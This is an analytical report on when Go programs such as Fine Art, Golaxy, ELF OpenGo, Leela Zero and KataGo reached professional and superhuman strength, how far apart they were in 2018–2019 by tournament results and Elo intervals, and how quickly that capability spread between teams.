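If PhoenixGo won 200 straight games, the lower end of the interval for its win rate would be 98%. But TechNode doesn't identify the opponents, and Fox is open to amateurs as well as professionals. We therefore can't date PhoenixGo's first win over a professional or its dominance, although it almost certainly played professionals on Fox. The best evidence that it was superhuman is indirect, and comes from its two wins in four games against Fine Art, which three months earlier had won 30 of 34 games while giving professionals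 two stones.

PhoenixGo clearly counts as a separate arrival in a tally of the strong programs that existed in April 2018, but it adds little to a tally of the organisations that could build one. A few engineers on the WeChat translation team wrote it alongside their normal work, from a published paper. It learned from games against itself, so it did not need Fine Art's network or game records. However, Tencent had already shown that it could build a strong program, and it supplied the servers for training PhoenixGo and the platform for testing it.

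It may also be evidence of a third kind, since the team needed only a paper, engineers who were not Go specialists, and spare computing power. 李 and 路, in *微信团队开源围棋AI技术PhoenixGo,复现AlphaGo Zero论文*, write that PhoenixGo's training improvements were meant to reduce the enormous computing resources AlphaGo Zero's method requires. They date the release of its code to 11 May 2018, about two weeks after the Fuzhou tournament.

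### Golaxy, from Ke Jie to its first title

Golaxy is the clearest example of the gap between when a program became strong and when it played in tournaments. On 27 April 2018 it beat Ke Jie in Fuzhou, while eight other programs were playing the preliminary rounds of a tournament there. Go4Go lists both events under the sponsor's name, as the Berry Genomics Cup. Golaxy was there only for the match with Ke, so the tournament did not include an engine that might have won it.

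By then Golaxy had beaten professionals in 28 of 30 games while giving up komi, all since its launch, which Sixth Tone dated to 12 April. Its first win and its dominance therefore have nearly the same date, but it may have taken much longer than two weeks to reach superhuman strength. Facebook trained ELF OpenGo in about two weeks, but used 2,000 GPUs. *European Championship 2018 final game (Pavol vs Ilya)* (Kachanovskyi, 2018) quotes You Xiaochuan, a professor who spoke for Golaxy's developer, as saying that Golaxy completed its training with less computing power and fewer training examples than AlphaGo. If so, its training probably began well before April, and the launch marks when the company was willing to show it.

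Golaxy won its first title on 15 August, three and a half months after its game with Ke. It had finished second to Fine Art in the Tencent competition in July, but Fine Art did not take part in the 2nd World AI Go Open in Nanning two weeks later. Golaxy played AQ in the final and won the first and third games as White. AQ won the second by half a point, and Golaxy won the fourth as Black after killing a large group, according to Uberdude. They played a fifth game the next day. Uberdude thought the final might be best of seven, and if the fifth game decided it, the score was 4–1.

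He took AQ's win as a sign that it was improving. Octopus beat ELF OpenGo for third place. Leela Zero had no official entry either. Someone from its community seems to have split off and entered as "Super Leela" after a dispute that Uberdude had seen on the project's web page.

The Nanning tournament showed that Golaxy was stronger than AQ in August 2018, which few people doubted. If Fine Art had entered, Golaxy might well have finished second again and not won its first title until December.

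Golaxy won the AI Ryusei 2018, in which 14 programs took part. According to the Igo & Shogi Channel's results, Rn finished first in the preliminaries and Golaxy second. The top six then played each other once, and Rn finished second behind Golaxy. LeYouAI, from China, was third, and Natsukaze, by Hiroshi Yamashita, the author of Aya, was fourth. None of the other engines that had finished first or second in 2017 or earlier in 2018 took part, and neither did ELF OpenGo or Leela Zero. The organisers named Golaxy best newcomer, nearly eight months after it had beaten Ke Jie.

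### Zen, ELF OpenGo and KataGo

Zen has the earliest title of any program on the list. According to CWI's records, it won the 9th UEC Cup on 20 March 2016, five days after the match in Seoul ended, when it still needed a three-stone handicap against a professional. Zen had been around for years by then, and its win shows that it was the strongest of the older generation of programs. Ordering the programs by first title therefore puts an older program first in a list meant to track how the new generation arrived.

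One remedy is to count only titles an engine won after reaching professional level. DeepZenGo's date then becomes 17 August 2017, when it won at Ordos, and Fine Art's March 2017 title becomes the earliest. It also matters which version of a program was playing. Zen and DeepZenGo had the same developers, but DeepZenGo's strength depended largely on neural networks, which Zen began using only in early 2016.

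ELF OpenGo, by contrast, had an excellent record against professionals but no title. Facebook announced the first 14 of its wins on 2 May 2018, which is again only the latest possible date for the program's arrival. The games took place in the weeks before, since the version that played them was trained in April. Golaxy beat Ke Jie five days before the announcement, which is far too short a gap to tell which program arrived first.

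Facebook had little reason to try to win tournaments with ELF. Facebook (2018) published the code and the trained model under the BSD licence, which lets anyone use and adapt them, and hoped that Go players would explore the program's strengths and weaknesses. Anyone could therefore enter ELF in a tournament, and its fourth place at Nanning may reflect the computer and settings of whoever was running it.

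When David Wu released KataGo in 2019, only two of the ten events remained. The top four at Rizhao that August were Fine Art, Golaxy, HanDol and Leela Zero, according to Power, and the finalists at the UEC Cup in December were Golaxy and AQZ. KataGo may have entered one of these events and finished lower, but there is no sign that it did.

KataGo appeared in tournaments later, often under other names. In the world championship for Go programs that ended in December 2020, the fourth-place program was listed as LeelaZero, but forum member 0714952377 wrote in *Go AI World Championship 2020* that it was actually running an unofficial KataGo network trained by Chinese volunteers. TianGo, in third place, used several KataGo engines and networks and a large amount of hardware. *UEC Cup will be held tomorrow* (Yamashita, 2021) reports that a program entered as KataGo came third at the UEC Cup of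 March 2021, behind VisionGo and RankaGo, with three wins and two losses in the final league.

An engine's lack of titles is very little evidence that it played poorly. Wu had no company behind him that wanted a title, and anyone who did want one could download his program and enter it.

### The dates side by side

Fine Art and DeepZenGo recorded their first wins within three weeks of each other in November 2016, and Golaxy and ELF OpenGo followed about a year and a half later. Fine Art was clearly the first to dominate, and DeepZenGo was second only if its games on Tygem count. Zen was the first to win a title, Fine Art was second and PhoenixGo third, ahead of Golaxy. PhoenixGo has no date for a first win or for dominance.

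Two findings hold under every criterion. Fine Art reached each stage by March 2017, before any other new-generation program except DeepZenGo. Golaxy, PhoenixGo and ELF cannot be ranked by date, because Golaxy beat Ke Jie, PhoenixGo won at Fuzhou and Facebook announced ELF's results all between 27 April and 2 May 2018.

Fine Art's first win is the one against Jiang Weijie, and its date for dominance depends on Tencent's own figures. DeepZenGo's date for dominance is the day by which forum members had counted its 144 games. HanDol's five wins in January 2019 are too few to count as dominance, and the games may not have been even. Its first win in a game that was certainly even was the second game against Lee Sedol in December 2019. A dash means there is no public evidence, and the numbers in brackets are months since 15 March 2016.

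| Engine | First even-game win over a professional | Dominance of top professionals | First title at one of the ten events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zen, later DeepZenGo | 20 November 2016 (8) | 25 October 2017 (19), doubtful | 20 March 2016 (0) as Zen; 17 August 2017 (17) as DeepZenGo |
| Fine Art | 2 November 2016 (8), online | 14 February 2017 (11), online | 19 March 2017 (12) |
| PhoenixGo | – | – | 28 April 2018 (25) |
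| Golaxy | by 27 April 2018 (25) | by 27 April 2018 (25) | 15 August 2018 (29) |
| ELF OpenGo | by 2 May 2018 (26) | by 2 May 2018 (26) | – |
| HanDol | January 2019 (34), terms unknown | – | – |
| CGI | – | – | – |
| AQ | – | – | – |
| Leela Zero | – | – | – |
| KataGo | – | – | – |

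## How far apart the top programs were in 2018 and 2019

Arrival dates give the lag between two engines, which is the time between one reaching a level and the other reaching it. The gap is the difference in their strength on the same date, and it can be large even when the lag is short. Fine Art and DeepZenGo recorded their first wins over professionals 18 days apart, but Fine Art won five of their six games against each other at the main events of 2017.

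How long the weaker engine takes to catch up depends on how fast both engines improve. If it gains 70 Elo points a month and its rival doesn't improve, it closes a 210-point gap in three months. If both improve at the same speed, the gap never closes, even though each would easily beat its own version from a year earlier.

### From a match score to an Elo interval

For w wins and l losses, the Elo formula gives a rating difference of 400 × log10(w/l), so a 4–1 score gives an estimated gap of 241 points. The uncertainty range runs from the Elo difference for the lowest win rate that could reasonably have produced the score to the difference for the highest.

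For 4–1, the low end is the win rate p at which a result at least that good would come up only 2.5% of the time:

p⁵ + 5p⁴(1 − p) = 0.025

The low end is p = 0.284, or −161 Elo points. The high end is 0.995, or +918 points, the win rate at which the engine would lose at least one of five games only 2.5% of the time. So an engine that wins 4–1 might be 160 points weaker than its opponent, or strong enough to lose only one game in 200.

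A clean sweep sets no upper limit on the winner's lead. For a 7–0 result, the lower limit comes from solving p⁷ = 0.025, where p is the winner's chance of winning each game. This gives p = 0.590, a lead of at least 64 Elo points. If the only question is how small the lead could be, it is reasonable to put the whole 5% at the low end. Solving p⁷ = 0.05 then gives p = 0.652 and a lead of at least 109 points. The intervals below leave 2.5% at each end, like those in earlier sections, so they use the more cautious 64.

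The margin of error in a measured rating gap shrinks slowly as engines play more games. For two evenly matched engines, it is about 680/√n Elo points either way after n games, or 68 points after 100 games and 34 after 400. Every final between the top programs had far fewer than 100 games.

### The Tencent competition, June and July 2018

Fine Art won this competition, which its owner, Tencent, hosted. Eleven programs played seven Swiss rounds on 23 and 24 June. Yamashita posted the final table, and Bonobo's thread has most of the individual results. The top six were:

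| Place | Program | Wins out of 7 | Opponents' total wins | Lost to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fine Art | 7 | 27 | – |
| 2 | Leela Zero | 6 | 29 | Fine Art |
| 3 | ELF OpenGo | 4 | 30 | Fine Art, Leela Zero, AQ |
| 4 | Golaxy | 4 | 29 | Fine Art, Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo |
| 5 | AQ | 4 | 26 | Fine Art, Leela Zero, Golaxy |
| 6 | Octopus | 4 | 24 | Fine Art, Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo |

The thread doesn't name Fine Art's fifth-round opponent, but it must have been AQ for the opponents' wins to add up to 27. Fine Art therefore beat all five programs directly behind it, and Leela Zero beat the four below it. ELF OpenGo, Golaxy and AQ each beat one of the other two. Ingo Althöfer asked on the mailing list whether there was a real gap between the top two and everyone else.

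The top eight played a double round robin for the semi-final places. Leela Zero lost both its games to Fine Art, finished behind AQ and missed the semi-finals. Golaxy beat Fine Art once, the only Fine Art loss in the competition reported in the thread. That game was oddly short, and Uberdude thought Fine Art had misread a ladder, a mistake he had not known it to be prone to.

In the semi-finals, Fine Art beat AQ 3–0 and Golaxy beat ELF OpenGo 3–2. Fine Art then won the final against Golaxy 7–0. If the two had been equally strong, Fine Art would have had a 1 in 128 chance of winning all seven games, so the result is good evidence that Fine Art as Tencent ran it was stronger than Golaxy as its team ran it. Its lead could still have been as small as 64 Elo points, a win rate of 59%.

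The 7–0 score is also weak evidence of how far Fine Art led the rest of the field, because Golaxy was not clearly the second-best engine. ELF OpenGo had beaten it in the preliminaries, and the two won three games each across the preliminaries and semi-final. Including its loss to Leela Zero and its win over AQ, Golaxy won four games and lost four against these three programs outside the double round robin.

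### Rizhao and the UEC Cup in 2019

The World AI Open, held in Rizhao in August 2019, was part of a congress run by the Chinese Weiqi Association, so Tencent did not have the advantage of hosting. Power counted 14 programs: eight from China, two from South Korea and one each from Japan, Taiwan, Hong Kong and Belgium. According to Uberdude's *2019 China Securities Cup World AI Open* (2019), each side had 60 minutes and then ten periods of 40 seconds, somewhat more time than in the Tencent competition.

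Fine Art beat Golaxy 4–1 in the final. Go4Go lists the games, all of which ended by resignation. Fine Art won three on 24 August, lost the fourth the next day and won the fifth. The International Go Federation's report on the congress gives the result as "two games to three", which is probably a mistake. It also dates the final to "Saturday 25th", but 25 August was a Sunday.

At least one of Fine Art's wins was close. The second game lasted more than 315 moves, and near the end, members of the forum thread were still arguing about the last point or two. One of them followed the game with Leela Zero, whose estimate of Golaxy's winning chances fell from 75% to 43% within three moves. He didn't trust the figures, because Leela Zero had searched only a few hundred positions for some of them. Here too, a close finish is only weak evidence that the engines were close in strength.

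If the two engines were equal, Fine Art would win a first-to-four match by 4–1 or better 19% of the time, so the Rizhao final alone doesn't establish that Fine Art was ahead. Adding the Tencent competition does establish it, because Fine Art won 12 and lost 2 of their 14 games with known results, an estimated lead of 311 points with an interval from +50 to +697. One game from the double round robin is missing from this count, but the interval would stay above zero even if Golaxy had won it.

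Golaxy's better score in 2019 is little evidence that it was catching up. Fine Art lost one of the 12 games in the two finals. If the gap had not changed, there was about a 42% chance that this loss would come in one of the five 2019 games.

HanDol came third at Rizhao, Leela Zero fourth and Globis-AQZ fifth. Globis-AQZ had placed third in the first stage, and Power wrote that Japan had high hopes for it. Uberdude believed that Golaxy had knocked out Leela Zero in the semi-final. Without scores for those matches, the places below the final rank the programs but don't show how far apart they were.

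The same is true of the 11th UEC Cup in December, where Golaxy finished first and AQZ second. The list of past winners doesn't include the score of the final or the rest of the field. Golaxy also finished ahead of AQZ at Rizhao, and it had won a smaller AI event in Fuzhou that April, according to American Go E-Journal. The UEC Cup and Fuzhou wins are evidence about the gap between Golaxy and Fine Art only if Fine Art took part.

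### Comparison with 2017

In 2017 the leading engines beat one another, most clearly at Ordos. Nothing like that shows up in the results of 2018 and 2019 after the spring, when Fine Art beat every rival over any series of games. Fine Art's record against its closest rivals shows the change:

| Event | Rival | Fine Art won–lost |
|---|---|---|
| 10th UEC Cup, March 2017 | DeepZenGo | 2–0 |
| Ordos, August 2017 | DeepZenGo | 1–1 |
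| Ordos, August 2017 | CGI | 0–1 |
| AI Ryusei, December 2017 | DeepZenGo | 2–0 |
| Fuzhou, April 2018 | PhoenixGo | 2–2 |
| Tencent competition, June–July 2018 | Golaxy | 8–1 |
| Rizhao, August 2019 | Golaxy | 4–1 |

Up to April 2018 Fine Art won seven and lost four of these games, which corresponds to a lead of about 100 points. From June 2018 it won 12 and lost two, a lead of about 310. This is only weak evidence that Fine Art was pulling away from the field, because if its chance of winning had been the same throughout, at least four of its six losses would still have fallen in the earlier period 21% of the time.

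The opponents also changed. PhoenixGo, the last engine to hold Fine Art to an even score, was not on the entry list for the Tencent competition two months later. If Golaxy was weaker than PhoenixGo, Fine Art's record would have improved even without any progress against the field. The evidence that the gap widened after April 2018 is therefore suggestive at best, but the evidence that Fine Art was ahead of Golaxy is fairly strong.

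### What extra hardware could explain

An engine may lead because it has a better network and search or because it has more computing power. Tian and colleagues measured the effect of computing power using ELF OpenGo. They had its final network play against itself, with one side searching twice as many positions per move, and repeated this for searches of 800 to 25,600 positions.

The side with twice the search won 80–90% of its games as White, or 250–400 Elo points, but only 55–75% as Black, or 35–200 points. The middle of each range is about 325 points for White and 115 for Black. They differ because White has an advantage at a komi of 7.5, worth about 100 points here. Averaging the two figures cancels that advantage and gives about 220 points for a doubling of the search. A second test, with the prototype and the final network, gave about 200.

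Black's gain from doubling the search shrank almost to nothing as the searches grew, so the average gain at the largest sizes was probably closer to 160 points. Tournament engines' searches were at least that large. At 160 to 220 points per doubling, a computer three or four times as fast would account for all of Fine Art's estimated 311-point lead over Golaxy. If the true lead was at the low end of its interval, a computer about 20% faster would be enough. The final could easily have ended 7–0 because of hardware alone, since an engine with a 400-point lead, about two doublings, wins all seven games half the time.

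White's advantage does little to explain the Rizhao result. Fine Art won all three of its games as White and one of its two as Black. One extra game as White is worth only about 20 rating points averaged over the match.

Neither Tencent nor Golaxy's team seems to have published what its engine ran on. Kyle Biedermann, replying to Yamashita, had heard that Fine Art used a network of 80 blocks. A block is a group of layers, and most of its rivals had 15 to 40. According to *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019), the computing power needed to evaluate a position grows in proportion to the number of blocks. If the rumour was true, Fine Art needed four times the computing power of a rival with a 20-block network of the same width to search as many positions.

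In that case the two explanations overlap. A larger network usually judges positions better, but training it and running it fast enough to benefit both take a lot of hardware. Tencent's greater computing power would have let it train the better network and then use it in a match.

A match between Fine Art and Golaxy on identical machines would show how much of Fine Art's lead came from the hardware used on the day, but only their owners could have arranged one. The Rizhao results rule out the possibility that Fine Art won in 2018 because Tencent controlled the server. The 2018 and 2019 results support the view that Fine Art, as Tencent ran it, was ahead of Golaxy, but they don't show whether Golaxy would have been behind on the same computer.

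### Tests on equal hardware

Anyone can download the code and network weights of open engines and test the engines on equal terms. These tests also include far more games than any tournament match.

Facebook ran the largest match between two engines. When it announced ELF OpenGo on 2 May 2018, it reported 198 wins and 2 losses against Leela Zero, with Leela Zero on its default settings. (*Spatial Average Pooling for Computer Go* gives this as 200–0.) Default settings may not suit the hardware, but PyTorch's *Releases*, the page where Facebook published its game archives, describes a second match a day later in which Leela Zero ran its full tuning procedure first. Each side had a V100, a powerful data-centre graphics card, and 50 seconds a move, and neither could search on its opponent's time. ELF OpenGo won 980 games and lost 18. Facebook left out two more games that hung while Leela Zero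 was tuning.

The 980–18 score corresponds to a lead of 694 Elo points, with an interval from about 610 to 790, so tuning made little difference. Facebook was testing its own program against a rival's, but it published all 998 games.

Seven weeks later, the two engines met at the Tencent competition. Leela Zero won their game in the preliminaries and lost one in the second stage. An engine 694 points behind wins about one game in 55, so Leela Zero must have closed much of the gap, unless it was very lucky. The version Facebook tested had a 15-block network. At Tencent, Leela Zero used an unofficial 40-block network, which had trained on Leela Zero's games and some of ELF's, according to a member of Bonobo's thread. It also reportedly ran on six graphics cards, while ELF had one. If six cards searched six times as many positions, the extra hardware would be worth 400 to 570 points, based on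 the ELF experiment.

By early 2019, the order of the top programs depended on whether a test gave them equal numbers of positions to search or equal time. In a match reported in the forum thread *Elf OpenGo paper released*, a newer ELF network won 34 games and lost 60 against Leela Zero's network number 204, with both searching the same number of positions per move. That result puts Leela Zero about 100 Elo points ahead. But Uberdude pointed out that Leela Zero's network had 40 blocks and ELF's had 20, so Leela Zero probably took more than twice as long per move. With equal time, Leela Zero would be around 200 points weaker, which would put ELF OpenGo ahead by about 100.

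Wu tested KataGo against ELF OpenGo in three 400-game matches on a single V100 GPU. In one match, both engines searched 1,600 positions per move. In the other two, they had equal time per move, nine seconds and then 7.5 seconds. KataGo won all three by similar margins.

| Test | Games | What was equal | Stronger engine | Lead in Elo points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook, May 2018 | 998 | hardware and time (50 seconds) | ELF OpenGo over Leela Zero | 694 | 614 to 786 |
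| Forum thread, early 2019 | 94 | positions searched | Leela Zero over ELF OpenGo | 99 | 23 to 177 |
| Wu | 400 | positions searched (1,600) | KataGo over ELF OpenGo | 69 | 33 to 105 |
| Wu | 400 | hardware and time (9 seconds) | KataGo over ELF OpenGo | 81 | 45 to 117 |
| Wu | 400 | hardware and time (7.5 seconds) | KataGo over ELF OpenGo | 96 | 59 to 133 |

KataGo's lead of 70 to 100 points means it would win 60–64% of games. A tournament final of five or seven games would have been too short to detect that lead. Leela Zero went from almost 700 points behind ELF OpenGo in May 2018 to near parity by early 2019, even though ELF had also improved. If Leela Zero gained about 700 points in nine or ten months at equal time, it averaged roughly 70 a month.

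At that speed, Fine Art's estimated lead of 311 points would put Golaxy four or five months behind. This conversion is rough because nobody has published how fast the two closed engines were improving, and an engine near the top may gain more slowly than one catching up.

### Rating lists

Wu's rating list comes closest to placing all the engines from these years on one scale. He rated roughly every fifth Leela Zero network between numbers 30 and 225, along with KataGo's networks and ELF's final one, using about 21,000 games. Each engine searched 1,600 positions a move and chose its first 20 moves with some randomness to vary the openings. Leela Zero's last few networks rated well above ELF OpenGo. Wu warned that the list favours Leela Zero, because its final network had twice as many blocks and the ratings don't account for the extra computation.

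Fine Art and Golaxy are not on Wu's list because he could only test engines he could download. Programs don't have to be publicly available to play on the CGOS server, where PhoenixGo had played under an alias. In his post on the 2018 AI Ryusei, Yamashita rated the move-choosing network of his own program, Natsukaze, at around 2100 on the CGOS scale. But a CGOS rating belongs to one account, running on whatever computer its owner uses, so it is no better than a tournament place at separating a good network from a fast machine.

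Linking separate lists does not work well either. Wang and colleagues tried to estimate the strength of one version of AlphaZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaGo Zero, which had never played KataGo or a human. They used its results against versions of AlphaGo and against weaker programs whose human rank was roughly known. Depending on the reference point, their estimates ranged from the level of the top 300 human players to slightly superhuman. An estimate for Golaxy or Fine Art would need a similar chain of comparisons, with far fewer games at each step.

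### The best closed engine and the best open one

The distance between the best closed engine, whose owner keeps the weights private, and the best open one is the gap that matters most to everyone outside the companies. A closed engine won each of the last six events, ahead of every engine that was open at the time:

| Event | Best closed engine | Best open engines entered | Games between them |
|---|---|---|---|
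| Fuzhou, April 2018 | PhoenixGo and Fine Art | Leela Zero (3rd) | 3–0 to the closed engines |
| Tencent, June–July 2018 | Fine Art | ELF OpenGo, AQ (semi-finalists), Leela Zero | 8–0 to Fine Art |
| Nanning, August 2018 | Golaxy | AQ (2nd) | probably 4–1 to Golaxy |
| AI Ryusei, December 2018 | Golaxy | Rn, using Leela Zero's network (2nd) | score unknown |
| Rizhao, August 2019 | Fine Art | Leela Zero (4th) | score unknown |
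| 11th UEC Cup, December 2019 | Golaxy | unknown | unknown |

At the Tencent competition, Fine Art beat AQ four times, Leela Zero three times and ELF OpenGo once. These eight wins imply an average lead of at least 93 Elo points over the three, on the hardware each program used. Golaxy had no visible lead over the same engines that summer. Its 4–1 win over AQ in Nanning a few weeks later suggests it had one by then, but that score has the same very wide interval as the Rizhao final.

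Fuzhou is hard to classify because PhoenixGo was closed when it won and open two weeks later. Its four games there against Fine Art suggest that releasing its code brought open engines level with closed ones. But Tian and colleagues, without reporting a test, put the published PhoenixGo at about the level of Leela Zero, which they rated well below ELF OpenGo. If they are right, the version Tencent entered at Fuzhou probably had a stronger network than the published one, or a much faster computer.

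Rn, which finished second to Golaxy at the AI Ryusei, was also partly an open engine. Gian-Carlo Pascutto, the author of Leela Zero, pointed out in a reply to Yamashita that Rn combined his project's free network with rollouts, the semi-random games that older programs played out to estimate the winner. The network had trained with a komi of 7.5 and the tournament used 6.5, so the rollouts helped to correct its estimates. Rn's author, the hobbyist Kensuke Matsuzaki, confirmed this and added that rollouts did not seem to help when games used the komi the network had trained with.

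Leela Zero, the best-placed open engine at Rizhao, finished fourth. Uberdude considered Golaxy generally stronger than Leela Zero, but by a small enough margin that Leela Zero could still be right about an individual position. He noted that he did not know how many positions either engine had searched. Leela Zero's place understates how strong the freely available engines were by then, since KataGo does not seem to have taken part.

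## What the results show about the spread of the capability

Diffusion is the spread of a capability from the first team that has it to other teams and the public. In Go it took three forms: replication, in which another team trains its own engine to the same strength; release, in which a team publishes its code or network weights; and access, in which ordinary players can use a strong engine to analyse games or to play against.

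Developers of strong Go programs differed in how much they shared. Tencent's Fine Art had reached professional strength by early 2017, but the company kept its weights private, although people could play the engine on Tencent's server. Facebook released ELF OpenGo on the day it announced the first results. DeepMind did not release AlphaGo, but it published papers and self-play games and, according to Google, promised a teaching tool that would show AlphaGo's analysis of positions.

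A tournament tests whether teams can replicate the capability, provided that each entrant trained its own network. It reveals that a team has released its weights only when someone notices another entrant running them, and it provides almost no evidence about who has access to the capability.

### The argument for a quick spread

The games of 2016 to 2018 suggest an argument in four steps:

1. AlphaGo beat a top professional in March 2016.
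2. By March 2017 two other engines had beaten a professional in even games, and by mid-2018 at least five had a claim to superhuman play.
3. Their developers used methods that DeepMind had published.
4. The capability therefore spread within one to two years.

AlphaGo's 4–1 win over Lee Sedol in 2016 is good evidence of title-holder level but weak evidence of superhuman level, because the score is consistent with a true win rate as low as 28%. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) dates superhuman play to 2017 instead. It argues from AlphaGo Zero's record of 89 wins in 100 games against the version that had played Ke Jie. If that earlier version would have won more than 11% of its games against Ke, AlphaGo Zero would have won more than half. The condition almost certainly holds, since the earlier version won all three of its games against Ke, which puts the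 lower end of the confidence interval for its win rate at 29%. The argument assumes that a single number can describe playing strength.

The lag between AlphaGo and later programs depends heavily on when AlphaGo is taken to have become superhuman. If that was January 2017, when it won 60 online games, then Fine Art's claimed 90% win rate against champions began only six weeks later. But both records come from fast games. It is safer to count from AlphaGo's match against Lee in March 2016 and measure how long other programs took to match the level it showed there.

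### Was Ichiriki a fair test?

One objection to the second premise is that beating Ichiriki Ryo is not the same as beating Lee. Ichiriki had once beaten Lee, but each engine played Ichiriki only once, in a fairly fast game. DeepZenGo's win over Iyama Yuta in a three-hour game the same week is better evidence, though it came after two losses to other players of his class.

March 2017 is a sound date for another engine reaching professional level, but a doubtful one for the level AlphaGo had shown in Seoul. Fine Art had probably reached that level too, judging by its online games against Ke Jie and Park Junghwan, but the games were fast and the score comes from Tencent, its developer. ELF OpenGo's wins, announced in May 2018, are the first results by another engine that are at least as convincing as AlphaGo's 4–1 win over Lee Sedol. The lag after that match is 12 months if the March 2017 date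 is accepted and 26 months if it is not.

The five engines with a claim to superhuman play by mid-2018 are Fine Art, Golaxy, ELF OpenGo, PhoenixGo and Leela Zero. The claims of the first three are stronger because they have records against professionals, while PhoenixGo's rests mainly on its games with Fine Art. *Mobile Networks for Computer Go* (2020) lists Leela Zero among the open-source programs that reached superhuman level, but Leela Zero has no comparable record against professionals. The best evidence for its strength is that it beat ELF OpenGo and Golaxy in June 2018, reportedly using six graphics cards.

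### Published methods and parallel work

Tencent's Fine Art is the best-documented case of a team working from DeepMind's paper. Liu Yongsheng, who led the team, told Synced (2017) that the engine's architecture "more or less follows that of AlphaGo", as described in *Nature* in January 2016. He had no clear idea of how Go programs worked when a vice-president messaged him that month, asking whether he could build one and suggesting chess as a fallback. Liu read up on the subject over the Chinese New Year holiday, and the company formally started the project at the end of March.

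Liu said the team had found its own, better ways of generating training data from self-play, which made Fine Art unusually good at capturing races. The team also hired Luo Xihe, a 9-dan, as a training partner, and professionals helped find faults in the engine's games.

AlphaGo's win also showed other teams that a computer could play Go at this level. In the same month, Fortune (2016) reported that a Chinese computer Go team would challenge AlphaGo by the end of the year. No such match took place, but teams spend money more readily on a problem they know is solvable, and the win would have had this effect even if DeepMind had published nothing.

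The objection to the third premise is that much of the method already existed. Zen and Crazy Stone had been strong search programs for years. In *Reproducibility via Crowdsourced Reverse Engineering*, Tanksley and Wunsch (2019) trace the use of a neural network to screen moves to 1999, and training by self-play to 1997. Wunsch co-wrote both papers they cite for this, so he has an interest in the point. But he and Tanksley accept that nobody had applied these ideas at anything near AlphaGo's scale. *Trends and Observations in Computer Go*, by Leela Zero's author, describes several teams finding that image-recognition networks worked just as well in Go. By March 2016, Zen, Darkforest and Crazy Stone all had networks for choosing moves.

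In March 2016 the other programs apparently lacked a value network, but a year later both DeepZenGo and Fine Art had one. The pace of earlier progress also suggests that DeepMind's work sped up the others. The best programs had been gaining about half a stone a year against professionals, and in March 2016 Zen was about two and a half stones short of an even game. Closing that gap would have taken until 2021 at the old rate and until late 2018 at twice that rate, but it took one year. Some of the difference would have come from move-choosing networks without any help from DeepMind, though nobody can say how much.

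Combining search with neural networks did not guarantee superhuman play either. *Learning to Play* (2026), a book on reinforcement learning and games, sorts Go programs into three groups: hand-coded programs at medium amateur level, programs using Monte Carlo search at strong amateur level, and superhuman programs that combine that search with neural networks. Darkforest also combined the two, but in March 2016 it lost to a veteran 9-dan despite receiving a three-stone handicap.

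Resources probably mattered as well. The Future of Life Institute's *AlphaGo and AI Progress*, written before the Lee match, puts DeepMind's team at 15 to 20 people, large for a Go program, with significant computing power. Tencent's team had 13 people. Liu said that Fine Art used less hardware than DeepMind had reported for AlphaGo, and concluded that it hadn't won the UEC Cup through computing power. The comparison doesn't support his conclusion, because AlphaGo wasn't among the engines Fine Art beat in Tokyo, and most of them probably had less hardware than Fine Art.

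Tanksley and Wunsch also claim that attempts at replication "really went nowhere" until AlphaGo Zero, because the first AlphaGo had needed hundreds of thousands of games by strong players, which were hard to obtain. Fine Art's results in the spring of 2017 contradict this. It trained on human games as well as self-play, and its developer, Tencent, ran a large Go server. The claim is more accurate for open projects. Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and PhoenixGo all followed the AlphaGo Zero paper of October 2017, which removed the need for human games. It is unclear how much Golaxy relied on DeepMind's work. Its chairman claimed that it could reach AlphaGo's level after playing far fewer games, according to American Go E-Journal's *Golaxy, ELF OpenGo and Fine Art carry on AlphaGo’s pioneering work* (2018), but he did not publish a comparison.

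### Entrants that shared code or weights

Counting names on the results lists overstates how many teams had built a strong engine. TSGo played under a Chinese flag at Fuzhou in April 2018 and finished fourth. In the thread Vargo started, one member described it as based on the Japanese program AQ, and another treated the two as the same program.

The Leela family was larger. The final preliminary standings of the Tencent competition, in Bonobo's thread, list Octopus as "Leela Master", which suggests that it ran a network derived from Leela Zero's work. Leela Zero's own entry ran a volunteer's unofficial network. That volunteer did not go to Nanning in August, according to Uberdude, and the breakaway "Super Leela" apparently went instead. Rn, the runner-up at the AI Ryusei in December, also used Leela Zero's network.

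Nine names finished near the top of the main events of 2018, and they came from six training efforts:

| Training effort | Names near the top in 2018 | Trained by | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine Art | Fine Art | Tencent | no |
| PhoenixGo | PhoenixGo | Tencent | from May 2018 |
| Golaxy | Golaxy | Beijing Thinker Technology | no |
| ELF OpenGo | ELF OpenGo | Facebook | from May 2018 |
| Leela Zero | Leela Zero, Rn, probably Octopus | volunteers | from October 2017 |
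| AQ | AQ, TSGo | Yu Yamaguchi | yes |

Two of the six strong engines belonged to Tencent, so the six had five separate owners. Five of the engines had a claim to superhuman play, and those five had four owners. Even four may overstate the number of independent efforts, because three of the five teams were implementing the same paper.

Octopus and Rn are better evidence that strong programs were being released than that other teams could replicate them. Leela Zero's code came out in October 2017, and in June 2018 a program apparently built on Leela Zero's work finished sixth in a field of 11. People could enter such a network without being able to train one themselves, and this was also true of whoever ran ELF OpenGo at Nanning.

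A game between entrants with shared weights is also weak evidence of how well either team can build an engine. Leela Zero beat Octopus in June probably because it had a better-trained version of the same network or a faster computer.

### DeepMind's engine kept improving

One objection to the conclusion that the capability spread within one to two years is that DeepMind's own programs kept improving. *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports that AlphaGo Zero needed three days of training to overtake the version that beat Lee and 21 days to overtake the Master version. DeepMind stopped the training after 40 days. Fortune (2017) reported that AlphaGo Zero beat the older AlphaGo by 100 games to none, which implies a lead of at least 570 Elo points, using the lower end of the 95% interval. A rival that had only just matched AlphaGo's 2016 level when these results came out in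 October 2017 would therefore have expected to win fewer than one game in 27 against DeepMind's best engine.

The objection is right about catching up with DeepMind, but the argument is about when other programs reached a fixed level. That level is the relevant one for working out when professionals could expect to lose to several different programs, or when a student could have a teacher better than any human. Working out how long DeepMind's lead lasted would require comparing other programs with DeepMind's as they improved, and the tournament results don't provide that comparison.

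When AlphaGo retired on 27 May 2017, Demis Hassabis put Fine Art and DeepZenGo at around 9-dan level and said they had used deep-learning techniques similar to DeepMind's, the American Go E-Journal reported. He was also happy for others to use the research. His comments support the second and third premises, and he was in a good position to recognise the methods.

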